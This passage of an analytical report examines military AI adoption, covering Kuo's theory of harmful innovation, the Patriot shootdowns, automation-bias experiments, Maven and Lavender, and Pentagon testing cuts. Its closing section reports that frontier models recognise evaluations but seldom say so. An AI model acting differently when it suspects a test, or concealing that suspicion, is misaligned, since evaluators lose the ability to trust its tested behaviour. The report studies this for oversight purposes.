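European governments have shown more urgency since then. A British defence minister has called for cutting procurement times from six years to two, and Britain delivered 100,000 drones to Ukraine in 2025, ten times as many as in 2024. But Britain could supply those drones without reorganising its own army.

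### Does constraint lead to better choices?

Ruzic compares three ways of buying military AI. Under the Western model, buyers try to comply with rules and reduce risk before a system enters service, a process that typically takes five to ten years. Russia tests weapons in combat and accepts more failures. China, in Ruzic's account, combines Western technical depth with Russian speed. Ruzic treats Ukraine separately, as an emergency system that no country could reproduce without a comparable war.

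Ruzic's main claim is that constraint has produced better choices in Russia than abundance has in the West. Ruzic uses "constraint" to mean pressure to field cheap weapons quickly, and accepts that simply lacking parts or talent can make a military worse. Ruzic wants the Pentagon to judge weapons by their cost per target destroyed. In Ruzic's example, a $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, ten times as much as a $30,000 loitering munition that destroys one.

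The Skydio case and the Pentagon's failure to deliver Replicator's drones on time both support Ruzic. But the cost comparison relies on a hypothetical figure of 100 targets, and a Reaper that destroyed 1,000 would match the cheaper weapon's cost per target. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the Reaper's missiles, the value of its surveillance, and the cost of the separate aircraft that finds targets for a weapon like the Lancet. Cheap weapons also can't do every job. Ukraine relies on expensive Patriot missiles to stop Russia's fastest missiles, and Kostiuk and colleagues recommend a mix of cheap and expensive weapons for striking far behind the front.

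A bigger problem is that both of the constrained militaries Ruzic studies are at war. Ruzic would need a poor military at peace that adopted AI quickly to separate the effects of constraint from those of combat, and the comparison includes none. China also counts against the broad claim, because Ruzic describes it as rich and still capable of making the right choices. The Pentagon does too, because it launched GenAI.mil quickly despite its enormous budget.

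The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that militaries choose well when they find out quickly that something has failed and suffer the consequences if they keep it. War creates both conditions, but a peacetime force could partly imitate them by placing engineers in its units and paying companies for results, as Ruzic recommends.

### Money, organisation and threat compared

| Military | Money | Organisation | Threat | Observed use by December 2026 |
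|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Very high | Large and slow with weapons, faster with software | At war with Iran, but not for survival | Frontier models in offices and targeting; autonomous weapons limited |
| China | High | Strong direction, distrust of officers | Rivalry without war | Many trials and some exercises; routine use unknown |
| Russia | Medium, under sanctions | Fast links between makers and operators | Major war | AI-guided drones in combat |
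| Ukraine | Lower, but heavy spending on drones | Very fast feedback, some early resistance from commanders | Survival | Guidance modules widespread; people choose most targets |
| Israel | Medium | Flexible | Constant | AI targeting systems in combat |
| European NATO allies | High in total, but uneven | Slow coordination among many states | Rising since 2022 | Little public evidence of large-scale use |

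Wartime pressure best explains which countries have adopted AI on drones. Ukraine and Russia lead, although NATO's European members are much richer and neither Ukraine nor Russia had an obvious organisational advantage before the war. Organisation still affected how long each country took, as did commanders' doubts in Ukraine. Money mattered mainly because a country needed enough to cover the minimum cost, which is very low for a guidance module.

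In office work, by contrast, the fastest documented uptake of language models is in the United States, which launched GenAI.mil almost three months before it attacked Iran. Leaders' decision to give people access to a good commercial product explains this uptake better than the pressure of war does. China's leaders may have done the same, but nobody outside its military can yet tell.

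## How hurried adoption can weaken a force

Ranking militaries by how quickly they adopt AI makes sense only if adoption makes them better at fighting. Kendrick Kuo, a political scientist at George Mason University, studies major changes that made a force worse. *Dangerous Changes*, his 2022 article in International Security, sets out his argument about them, and his dissertation, *Military Magic*, tests it on several historical cases.

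### Kuo's theory of harmful innovation

Kuo treats innovation as an exchange in which a force gives up some of an old way of fighting to gain a new one, because its money, people and training time are limited. The force ends up weaker if what it gave up was worth more than what it gained.

According to Kuo, a service is most likely to make a bad exchange of old capabilities for new ones when its commitments grow while its resources shrink. Political leaders could drop some of the commitments or pay for a larger force, but both are unpopular. An innovation that is expected to let the service do more with less then looks like a way to avoid both. Senior officers gamble on it and, because money is short, fund it by cutting older capabilities before they have good evidence that it works.

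The mistake becomes clear in war, when the new capability cannot carry out the service's missions alone and the enemy exploits the gaps left by the cuts. Units then have to relearn the older methods while fighting. In this theory, pressure raises the risk of a bad choice but does not guarantee one, and a service with plenty of money may also choose badly.

### British and German tanks

Kuo's main case is the British army between the world wars. It had to police an empire at its largest and, from 1925, help guarantee Germany's borders with France and Belgium. Meanwhile, governments cut its budget on the assumption, first made in 1919, that Britain would not fight a major war for ten years.

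Tank enthusiasts such as J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart proposed fast formations made up almost entirely of tanks, which would drive around an enemy's flank and attack its headquarters and supplies. This would take far fewer soldiers than the methods of 1918, in which infantry, artillery and tanks advanced together.

The army began testing the idea in 1927 with its Experimental Mechanised Force, and the results were mixed at best. In a 1934 exercise, an ordinary infantry division trapped a large mobile force. Tank officers blamed the commander. They had some reason to distrust the result, because the organisers had deliberately made the exercise hard for the tanks. As usual in peacetime, both sides could explain away the evidence. The army went on to build armoured divisions with many tanks, few infantry and little practice in working with artillery.

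These divisions did badly in North Africa in 1941 and the first half of 1942. German tanks would retreat to lure the British onto hidden anti-tank guns. Artillery could have suppressed the guns, but British tanks often attacked without it. In Operation Battleaxe in June 1941, the British lost about half their tanks in three days. The army did better from July 1942, as it returned to something like its methods of 1918. At the Second Battle of El Alamein that autumn, infantry advanced behind a huge artillery barrage with tanks in support, and the British won.

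The German army also adopted tanks, but added them to its existing methods. Its panzer divisions trained tanks, infantry, artillery and engineers to fight together. Most of the army still marched, and Tuck (2023) notes that the German army used more horses than the British army had in the First World War. German generals expected to rearm, and from 1933 Hitler gave them the money, so they had less reason to treat the tank as a substitute for everything else.

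This reverses the familiar story that conservative British generals ignored the tank pioneers while the Germans listened. Liddell Hart did much to spread that story, and historians have been refuting it since the 1980s.

The evidence from the desert supports Kuo's argument but does not isolate the effect of tactics. The British had more tanks than the Germans in most of the early battles, so a shortage of tanks cannot explain the defeats. By El Alamein, however, they had about twice as many as the Germans and Italians together, including new American Shermans, and the German commander, Erwin Rommel, had lost his best sources on British plans. The British would probably have done better that autumn even with their old tactics, though perhaps not well enough to win.

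The British army took almost twenty years to do this. "Hurried" adoption in Kuo's sense therefore means committing to something before the evidence justifies it, which even a slow organisation can do.

### Why the research contains so few failures

Stephen Rosen looked for cases like this in the United States and reported in *Winning the Next War* that he found no clear example of a bad innovation. The American mistakes he found were all failures to innovate. If he is right, American commanders should worry much more about moving too slowly than too quickly.

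Kuo replies that scholars have built their theories almost entirely on successes because they assume innovation helps. This is a fair criticism of the field, but it is weaker against Rosen, who at least searched for failures.

Kuo's American cases are a better answer. One compares the Air Force and Navy, which both developed strategic air warfare after 1945 and then had to fight in Korea. The Air Force had concentrated on long-range atomic bombers, and in 1950 it was badly out of practice at supporting ground troops. But American forces of every kind had shrunk since 1945, so its focus on bombers was only part of the problem.

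The other case is the Army's "pentomic" division of the late 1950s. The Army was short of money and afraid of becoming irrelevant in a nuclear war, so it reorganised its divisions into five scattered battle groups that could survive atomic strikes. Commanders found the groups hard to control and too weak for a long conventional fight, and the Army dropped the design within a few years. It never fought a war with these divisions, so nobody knows how much harm they would have done.

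Rosen's finding therefore looks too strong, especially for years when budgets were falling. But a few cases cannot show how often innovation does harm.

### Optimism about new weapons

Even services that are not desperate tend to expect too much of new technology. In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, Herbert Lin (2026) gives several American examples. In 1966 the secretary of the Army told Congress that engineers had solved all the major problems of a missile defence system. The only operational site opened in 1975 and closed within months. The Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic gun before cancelling it in 2021.

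Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, traces this optimism partly to ordinary psychology, such as planning around the best case. Military culture adds to it by rewarding a "can-do" attitude. The Army spent at least $19 billion on Future Combat Systems, a family of networked vehicles and drones, before cancelling it. A RAND study found a belief within the programme that managers had to stay positive, rather than dwell on problems, to keep people motivated. Managers also compete for money, so a manager who is candid about a weapon's faults may lose funding to a less candid one.

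Officials can also underestimate a new technology. In 1977 government auditors criticised the satellite navigation system now called GPS because its future users had not formally established a need for it. Herbert Lin thinks people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The examples illustrate this but do not prove it, since most are programmes chosen because officials had oversold them.

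Most of these failures also wasted money but did not weaken the force in battle, because the services kept their older weapons. Nazi Germany's "wonder weapons" are closer to what Kuo describes. The V-2 missile and the Me 262 jet fighter were technically remarkable, but they took resources from ordinary weapons that Germany needed more.

Herbert Lin finds both successes and failures in military AI. The Air Force uses machine learning to predict when parts will fail on more than 3,000 aircraft, and mechanics can easily check the predictions by inspecting the parts. An experimental target-recognition program did much worse. Its developers had trained it on images of a single missile seen at a slant, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right only about 25% of the time, yet it reported 90% confidence in its wrong answers, so an operator in the field would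 have had no warning that it was failing.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army had a problem of this kind during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot, its main air defence missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23, a Patriot crew hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. On April 2, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot.

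Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the crew believed it was heading for them. They received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had focused on recognising threats, not false alarms.

In the second case, the system mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that officers ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired.

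The crews had reasons to trust the system. A ballistic missile leaves very little time to think, so the Army designed Patriot to run largely automatically and trained its operators to rely on the software. Kane and Chaudhry write that the automatic mode conditioned operators to always trust its outputs. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that operators had no way to question the sensor data when the system's assumptions no longer held.

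The task force also criticised the equipment used to identify friendly aircraft and the weak links between Patriot and other sensors, and it recommended giving operators more control. It noted that about 60 Patriot units had operated under 41,000 aircraft sorties. Radar crews had so many chances to see a friendly aircraft that even a very rare error was likely to kill somebody. Rare errors are likewise likely to occur in any AI system that makes thousands of judgements a day.

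Researchers disagree about where the main fault lay. CNAS (2017), introducing a report by the Army psychologist John Hawley, describes a mix of human and machine failures. Ding (2024) puts more weight on earlier decisions by procurement officials and contractors, who developed the software without enough contact with the soldiers who would use it. These explanations are largely compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Better training would help crews doubt a false alarm, while earlier contact with users might have prevented the alarm.

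Giving people more control does not always help. Ding also studied the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew, under stress, reported that it was descending towards them.

Kane and Chaudhry use the Patriot case to warn against the Pentagon's 30-day target for deploying new models. The case is a good warning about trust but a less obvious one about haste, because, as they say, Patriot was a mature, narrow system with decades of testing behind it. More time would have helped only if the testers had spent it on how crews would respond when the machine was wrong.

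### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, describes experiments in which more than 500 people took part in two simulations of drone strikes. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one again without its mark. They had to say whether it showed an enemy or civilians and whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, and they could change their answer.

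Participants did not know that the robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their decision in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before the advice to about 50% after it, no better than chance.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The researchers' description of the adviser's competence also affected the results.

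If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make matters worse by moving them from distrust to overconfidence. But both studies tested members of the public, who had little training in the task and nothing at stake. Trained officers might be better at resisting bad advice, or they might reject good advice, which can also lead to deaths. The random robot is an extreme case, because nobody can gain by following it. Deferring to a system that is usually right will often improve results, and the difficulty is noticing when it is wrong.

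Language models may make the exceptions harder to notice because their wrong answers are as fluent as their right ones. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those figures come mostly from models released in 2024 and answering from memory, so they are a poor guide to current models' error rates. Users will also get less practice at catching errors as models improve.

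### How accurate is Maven?

The most recent public accuracy figures for Maven that Kane and Chaudhry could find in August 2026 date from 2024. In tests by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Bloomberg's original report said Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in snow.

The figures predate today's models and the war with Iran, and Maven may have improved a great deal since. They also cover only Maven's image recognition, not Claude's work with its output. If the image recognition misidentifies a building, a language model that ranks a list well can still put that building near the top.

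Accuracy matters more as targeting speeds up, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the percentages apply to every target processed. Analysts who process 100 targets a day at 84% accuracy make 16 mistakes, while software that processes 1,000 at 60% makes 400. The software also finds 600 real targets instead of 84, which is why commanders want it. But reviewers then have 25 times as many errors to catch, and they can catch them only if they are given enough time.

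Outsiders also cannot assume that AI caused a particular error. An American strike on a school in Iran killed 156 people, including 120 children. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, not a distinct AI mistake. Faster targeting could still make such failures more common if it leaves less time to check old information.

### The dispute over Lavender

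The best-known claims about rushed human review concern Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the military knew it was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male.

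The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and Israeli military rules.

The two accounts agree that Lavender exists and that people made the final decisions. They differ on whether it labelled individuals as suspects and on how seriously analysts checked the results. Outsiders cannot settle this without the military's records. Several officers gave similar descriptions, which makes the claims hard to dismiss, but those officers may not have seen how every unit worked.

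If the magazine's figures are right, about 3,700 of the people marked were not militants. One person could have reviewed the entire list in about 206 hours, roughly five working weeks. At that speed, a reviewer could catch an obvious mix-up but not re-examine the evidence against anyone.

### Which of Kuo's conditions hold for AI

Kuo told the Schar School that the question of whether innovation always improves a military is particularly important now, as militaries grapple with emerging technologies (*When a Military Innovates, Is It Always an Improvement?*, 2025). His published tests use historical cases, so the comparison below applies his theory to a case he has not tested.

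| Step in the theory | British army before 1939 | US military and AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments grow | A larger empire and a guarantee in Europe | Yes: a war with Iran on top of rivalry with China |
| Resources shrink | Large cuts in money and troops | Mostly no: a budget request of $961.6 billion for 2026 |
| The service bets on a new capability | Formations made up mainly of tanks | Partly: an "AI-first" strategy, but a small share of spending |
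| It cuts proven capabilities | Infantry and artillery working with tanks | Partly: helicopter units are making way for drones |
| The new capability fails by itself in war | North Africa, 1941–42 | Unknown against an opponent of similar strength |

The second condition is the most debatable. *The Next National Defense Strategy*, published by the Army War College, warns that the costs of American aims are rising faster than the means the country seems willing to provide. Herbert Lin likewise thinks the United States has often had commitments larger than its resources. But commitments can outgrow resources even while budgets are rising. Britain's army faced years of budget cuts, which put far more pressure on it to find a cheap substitute.

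Kuo's theory therefore gives more reason to worry about drones than about language models. The Army made its helicopter cuts before anyone knew whether drones could do the same work in a war unlike Ukraine's. No service has had to give up a brigade to buy accounts on GenAI.mil. Ukraine's resources are stretched much further than America's, but Ukraine quickly learns from combat which bets were wrong, and Kuo's theory is about bets made in peacetime.

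The Pentagon has also weakened one way of finding out early that a new capability needs help from an old one. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the staff of its operational testing office roughly in half. The cut did not reduce a fighting force, but testers are among the people best placed to notice such a need.

With language models, the more likely loss is human skill, which would not appear in any budget. Analysts who rarely search images themselves may get worse at it, and young officers may never learn to write a plan without help. *Five Costs of Military Innovation* (Andrews and Macdonald, 2016) made a similar argument about earlier technologies, warning that skills can waste away when resources move elsewhere and that unmanned weapons make a force depend on satellites that an enemy can attack. A headquarters that depends on AI is similarly vulnerable if jamming can cut it off from its models.

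There is no public evidence yet that these skills are declining, and AI may prove reliable enough that some of them no longer matter. Those that still matter could be hard to recover once lost. In the desert, the British army could return to the methods of 1918 partly because many of its senior officers had learned them as young men. A military that relies on AI for a generation may have nobody left who remembers how to work without it.

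## How delay can weaken a force, and which checks are worth keeping

Delay can also kill people. During the Iraq war, American troops urgently asked for mine-resistant vehicles to protect them from roadside bombs, and Steckler writes that delays of several years led to the deaths of hundreds of soldiers and marines. The harm from waiting is easy to underestimate because investigators can rarely trace a death to a weapon that arrived too late, while they can usually trace one to a weapon that failed, as they did after the Patriot shootdowns.

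### Why caution may be a liability

Horowitz told ChinaTalk he worries that American companies will lead the world in AI breakthroughs while the government lags in using them. He blames old bureaucracy, the budget system and relations between the executive and Congress. Ruzic likewise describes the American gap as institutional rather than technological. Few of these obstacles exist to make AI safer, so the government could probably remove many of them at little risk.

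Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, call the choice between fast adoption and responsible use a "false dichotomy". In their view, the Pentagon's human oversight and accountability rules already guarded against catastrophic risks, and the greater danger was that successful trials never spread. Their best example of one that did spread is a system that combines data from across the services for regional command centres. Its developers worked directly with its future users and had a basic version working in 18 months. The Pentagon deployed it worldwide six months later. Plumb had run the office responsible, which is a reason to discount the praise a little.

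The Pentagon had just moved that office into its research department, and Plumb and Horowitz predicted that this would slow adoption. They were wrong about office software, since the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil about four months later. Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon cyber official, had welcomed the move in Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails*, arguing that researchers could work out AI's faults quickly without disrupting military operations.

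A military that starts late may also have little time to catch up once a major war begins, and may suffer from rushing as well as from the delay. Steckler points out that the United States had two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War, and still rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete. It lost more B-29s to engine problems than to enemy fire.

### What went wrong with Replicator

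Replicator is a clear case of American slowness. By August 2025, it had delivered only hundreds of its promised thousands of drones. Most of those drones were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a main cause. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, had decided to use the services' existing budgets, partly to avoid creating new bureaucracy. The services then insisted on their usual contracts, which were slower than the alternatives. Separate offices handled the purchase of the Switchblade's aircraft and its munition. Steckler also blames a shortage of manufacturing capacity.

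None of this shows that the Pentagon tested too much. According to Steckler, limited early testing left the Switchblade unprepared for jamming in Ukraine. The units that received Replicator's drones got no new doctrine for using them. The programme was slow to buy weapons and careless about whether they would work, so cutting tests would not have solved its problems.

The Pentagon can move faster than this. In summer 2025 it gave SpektreWorks, a small company, a $30 million contract for a cheap attack drone called LUCAS. The drone was flying in combat less than a year later. But SpektreWorks had copied a design that already worked, Iran's Shahed drone, and it is unclear how many LUCAS drones the company can build.

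### A government with no experience of AI

Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) makes a broader argument about the whole US government. It focuses mainly on civilian agencies, since the Pentagon already accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts. It argues that a government that barely uses AI will be unable to oversee the companies that make it or defend the country against its misuse. Agencies may need AI tools to check models for safety, stop cyberattacks and supervise other AI systems. Without experienced staff, they will also struggle to judge what companies are selling them.

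A fixed delay can do more harm if progress speeds up. Suppose AI improves by 10 points a year on some scale. An agency that is always a year behind is then 10 points behind. If the yearly gain doubles to 20 and then again to 40, the same delay leaves the agency 20 points behind, and then 40.

Forethought also argues that agencies that put off adopting AI are likely to adopt it in a crisis, when they have the least time for testing and the models are more powerful. The B-29 fits this pattern, though Forethought relies more on reasoning than on historical cases.

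The Pentagon's record counts against the claim that using AI builds the ability to oversee it. The Pentagon was the government's heaviest user of AI, yet Kane and Chaudhry found in August 2026 that no part of it could independently evaluate generative AI at the scale the department needed. An officer who drafts memos with a chatbot learns something about its mistakes, but not how to test a targeting system. The government has to hire and train evaluators deliberately, which Forethought also recommends.

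### Why caution may be an asset

Plummer thinks slowness has protected the Pentagon from its own enthusiasm for new technology, even though that slowness comes mostly from bureaucratic inertia. Plummer's evidence is that the Army has repeatedly reorganised around technologies that then disappointed. With the pentomic division and Future Combat Systems, for example, the Army changed its structure, or began to, before it knew what the technology could do.

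Plummer advises moving fast on office work but waiting before reorganising combat units. This is sensible partly because office changes are much easier to reverse. An office can stop using a chatbot in a day, while rebuilding a disbanded brigade takes years.

Waiting in this sense takes a good deal of work. Plummer wants Congress to pay for replacing the Pentagon's oldest computer systems, some of which date from the 1970s and cannot safely host advanced models. Plummer also wants combat commands to run more field experiments, to find faults and learn what a later reorganisation might require. No AI system would enter the chain of steps that leads to a strike until an independent team had tried to break it. The US Navy took a similar approach to aircraft carriers, experimenting with them for two decades while keeping its battleships.

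The historical argument is weaker than the advice. Plummer chose the cases because they went badly, yet included AirLand Battle, a doctrine from the end of the Cold War that Plummer also calls one of the most successful in modern American history. Some of the advice is also out of date, because two months after Plummer wrote, American forces were using Claude to help rank targets in Iran. That doesn't prove Plummer wrong, since nobody has published figures on the targeting's accuracy.

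### How safe is safe enough?

Plummer leaves open how reliable a military AI system has to be. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that somebody has to settle that question before any test can mean much. Engineers use a risk threshold, the level of risk above which people must act to reduce it. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed this approach during the Cold War. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Starr also held that experts should measure risks and democratic institutions should decide which ones to accept.

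Nobody has set such thresholds for military AI. Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute say that AI companies have instead set looser standards of their own and used rivalry with China to justify them.

Thresholds matter all the more when one AI system depends on another, because errors add up. Suppose one model translates an intercepted call, a second matches the speaker to a name and a third ranks that person as a target. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 86% of the time:

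0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86.

Engineers expect far more of equipment that protects lives. The least demanding of their four standard safety levels allows a device to fail 1–10% of the times it is needed, and the strictest allows at most 0.01%. The figures are not directly comparable, because a wrong target suggestion is less serious than a failed safety device if a person has time to catch the mistake.

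The comparison with nuclear power is imperfect because a power station has no enemy. If an air-defence system arrives a year late, the missiles it would have stopped kill people. A threshold for military AI would have to count those deaths as well as the ones the system causes. Starr's method weighs risks against benefits, so it could include them in principle, but deaths in a war that may never happen are much harder to estimate than deaths from a reactor.

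### Do operators reject tools they don't trust?

Kane and Chaudhry argue that careful testing speeds adoption because commanders use what they trust and avoid what they don't. Steckler agrees that trust will determine how widely the military uses AI. His two good examples are a warship captain who put off an AI update during the fighting with the Houthis and squadrons that left their Shadow drones at home.

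The argument fits Maven less well, since the number of users doubled in 2026 even though the latest public accuracy figures were two years old. Users may have seen better evidence in private, or they may have got used to the system. The experiments on automation bias suggest that people will defer even to a machine whose answers are no better than guesses.

Test results may persuade officers to adopt a useful tool or stop them from relying on a poor one. Only the first effect speeds adoption, but the second is at least as valuable because troops cannot always refuse what they are given. Steckler cites the M-16 rifle, which the military rushed to Vietnam. Marines had to fight with it even though it was highly prone to failure.

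### Security accreditation and capability evaluation

Two of the Pentagon's checks on AI, security accreditation and capability evaluation, are easy to confuse. Accreditation assesses whether a program would endanger the network that hosts it, and ends in an authority to operate. Evaluation examines whether the system does what its maker claims, under what conditions, and how it fails.

Kane and Chaudhry write that a single authorisation can take 12 to 18 months. That timeline suited software that rarely changed, because reviewers examine one fixed version. At the current pace of releases, a frontier model could be two to four versions out of date by the time officials approve it. Congress has written continuous authorisation into law and told the services to accept one another's approvals. But in a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers, nobody reported getting an authorisation in under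 six months, and a second service often repeated the whole review.

Some models become available sooner. Google's same-day release of Gemini 3.5 Flash suggests that accreditation can be quick when officials approve a supplier's service once instead of re-approving each new version.

Kane and Chaudhry would give frequently updated models provisional accreditation by default and then monitor them continuously. They would keep capability evaluation as a separate, independent check, however fast accreditation becomes. This distinction makes sense because monitoring can replace only part of a security review. Security staff can watch a network for suspicious activity and cut off a program that causes it, but they would not learn from network monitoring that a model had mistaken a clinic for a barracks.

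Accreditation does protect the military from some dangers. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that commercial models give attackers new ways into military systems, for example by tampering with training data. Eoyang notes that Chinese hackers have used stolen passwords to pass as legitimate users, and could use the same method to alter an AI system's output. Continuous monitoring might miss both kinds of attack. A provisional approval is therefore easier to justify for a chatbot that drafts unclassified memos than for a system that holds war plans.

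By contrast, the Pentagon does too little evaluation. Kane and Chaudhry say it relies on benchmarks that the companies provide, which is a conflict of interest. They want universities and federally funded laboratories to independently test each new version of a model. The testers would compare the model with human analysts on classified data, try to trick it, and measure how carefully people check its output when working at wartime speed.

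Khlaaf and Myers West object to the term "capability evaluation" because AI companies often use it for general tests, such as puzzles, which reveal little about how a model will do a particular military job. They point to aviation, where regulators approve each aircraft design against specific requirements. The tests Kane and Chaudhry propose are specific enough to meet most of this objection, but the two papers still disagree about comparing AI with people. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a safety standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. They have a point, since a model that matched the analysts' 84% accuracy could still do more harm if it repeated one mistake a thousand times in an hour. The comparison helps in deciding whether a tool is worth having, but not whether it is safe.

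A poorly designed test can also make people too cautious. Several studies found that language models playing national leaders escalated crises unpredictably, often to nuclear war. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) describes a follow-up study in which telling a model to be cautious or to consider de-escalation made it escalate significantly less. Evaluators need to test a model with the instructions and safeguards the military would give it.

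A unit that already has a working version can keep using it while a new one is tested, so a six-week evaluation only delays the improvement by six weeks. That delay is usually tolerable for drafting and logistics. It could matter more in cyberwarfare, where an opponent may already have the newer model, or when a unit has no earlier version to use in the meantime.

### Which of Steckler's eight barriers protect anything

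Steckler groups the obstacles to military AI into eight barriers. He wants the Pentagon to break some of these barriers, but to keep testing and oversight and modernise them. The table builds on his recommendations, but assigning each barrier to a single category takes some judgment.

| Barrier | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Only delays | Nobody benefits when a drone cannot recognise its target |
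| Cultural inertia | Only delays | It slows good ideas and also keeps bad programmes going |
| Industrial challenges | Mostly delays | Too few factories protect nobody, though a ban on Chinese parts reduces dependence on a rival |
| Bureaucratic processes | Both | Split offices slowed Replicator, but some paperwork defines what a weapon must do |
| Political obstacles | Both | Congress protects local jobs, but also checks how the military spends money |
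| Integration complexities | Both | Training and new doctrine take time, and units need them to use AI well |
| Testing and evaluation | Mostly protects | It finds faults before an enemy does |
| Oversight constraints | Mostly protects | Human approval slows strikes, but makes someone answerable for them |

Bureaucratic rules are the hardest to sort because the same rule can cause harmful delay and provide a useful check. The Pentagon recently abolished its notoriously slow formal process for deciding what new weapons must be able to do. Steckler supports faster buying but worries that companies may no longer know what to build. He wants to replace the old process with minimum standards, including rules to ensure that systems bought by different services can work together.

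Testing also takes money and time. According to RAND figures that Steckler cites, it accounts for 21% of the cost of developing a fixed-wing aircraft. The Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew in 2013 but was not cleared for operations until 2019, and the Navy decided to retire it in 2024. Yet rushing can delay a system even longer. The developers of THAAD, a missile defence system, began testing it in 1995 and had years of failures, which the manufacturer blamed on hurried development and poor quality control. The Army did not field it until 2008.

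How much testing a weapon needs depends on what happens if it fails. Ukraine has cut its approval time for drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if a drone goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". That works for a cheap drone that a pilot controls, but it would not work for targeting software used across a whole war, because a faulty result may go unnoticed and the people it harms may be civilians.

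Human oversight also takes time. Pilots told Steckler that they waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Existing policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but leaves much of the meaning of "appropriate" to commanders. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group where Plummer works, argues that Congress should set a minimum level of human involvement in law. A legal minimum would be harder for a defense secretary to waive, but Congress would have to write it carefully because, as Steckler notes, full autonomy can save lives when a system has seconds to stop a missile heading for a city.

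### The cuts to the testing office

The Pentagon has weakened one of the checks that most clearly protect its troops. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Kane and Chaudhry write that Hegseth cut roughly half its staff in May 2025 and gave the office seven days to carry out the cut. Steckler puts the reduction at nearly 74% of staff and 80% of the budget. They may have counted differently, for example by including or leaving out contractors.

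Hegseth wrote in his memorandum that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. This is a reasonable concern in a department with so many layers of review. The services run their own operational tests, so testing did not stop. But a service that has spent years on a weapon has reasons to want good results, so a second, independent opinion is useful.

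The office has since stopped overseeing nearly 100 programmes, and Kane and Chaudhry say it has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Office began developing better tests in spring 2026 but then lost staff to a buyout programme and a return-to-office order. Steckler would instead hire people to attack AI systems as an enemy would, for example by corrupting their data or fooling their sensors.

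Congress has tried to fill part of the gap. Its defence act for the 2026 fiscal year authorised a testing sandbox (a controlled environment for trying out AI), a team from across the department to evaluate models, and a subcommittee to decide who is accountable for overseeing AI. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August 2026 that the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three and set up none of them.

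These delays are hard to justify on grounds of efficiency. The launch of GenAI.mil showed that the Pentagon can build something new quickly when its leaders care about the result.

### Models that suspect they are being tested

Even a well-funded testing office would face the newer problem that frontier models increasingly recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, so evaluators need to check how the agents behave. Good behaviour prompted by signs of a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in service.

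Evaluators cannot rely on a model to disclose that it suspects it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in the institute's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%.

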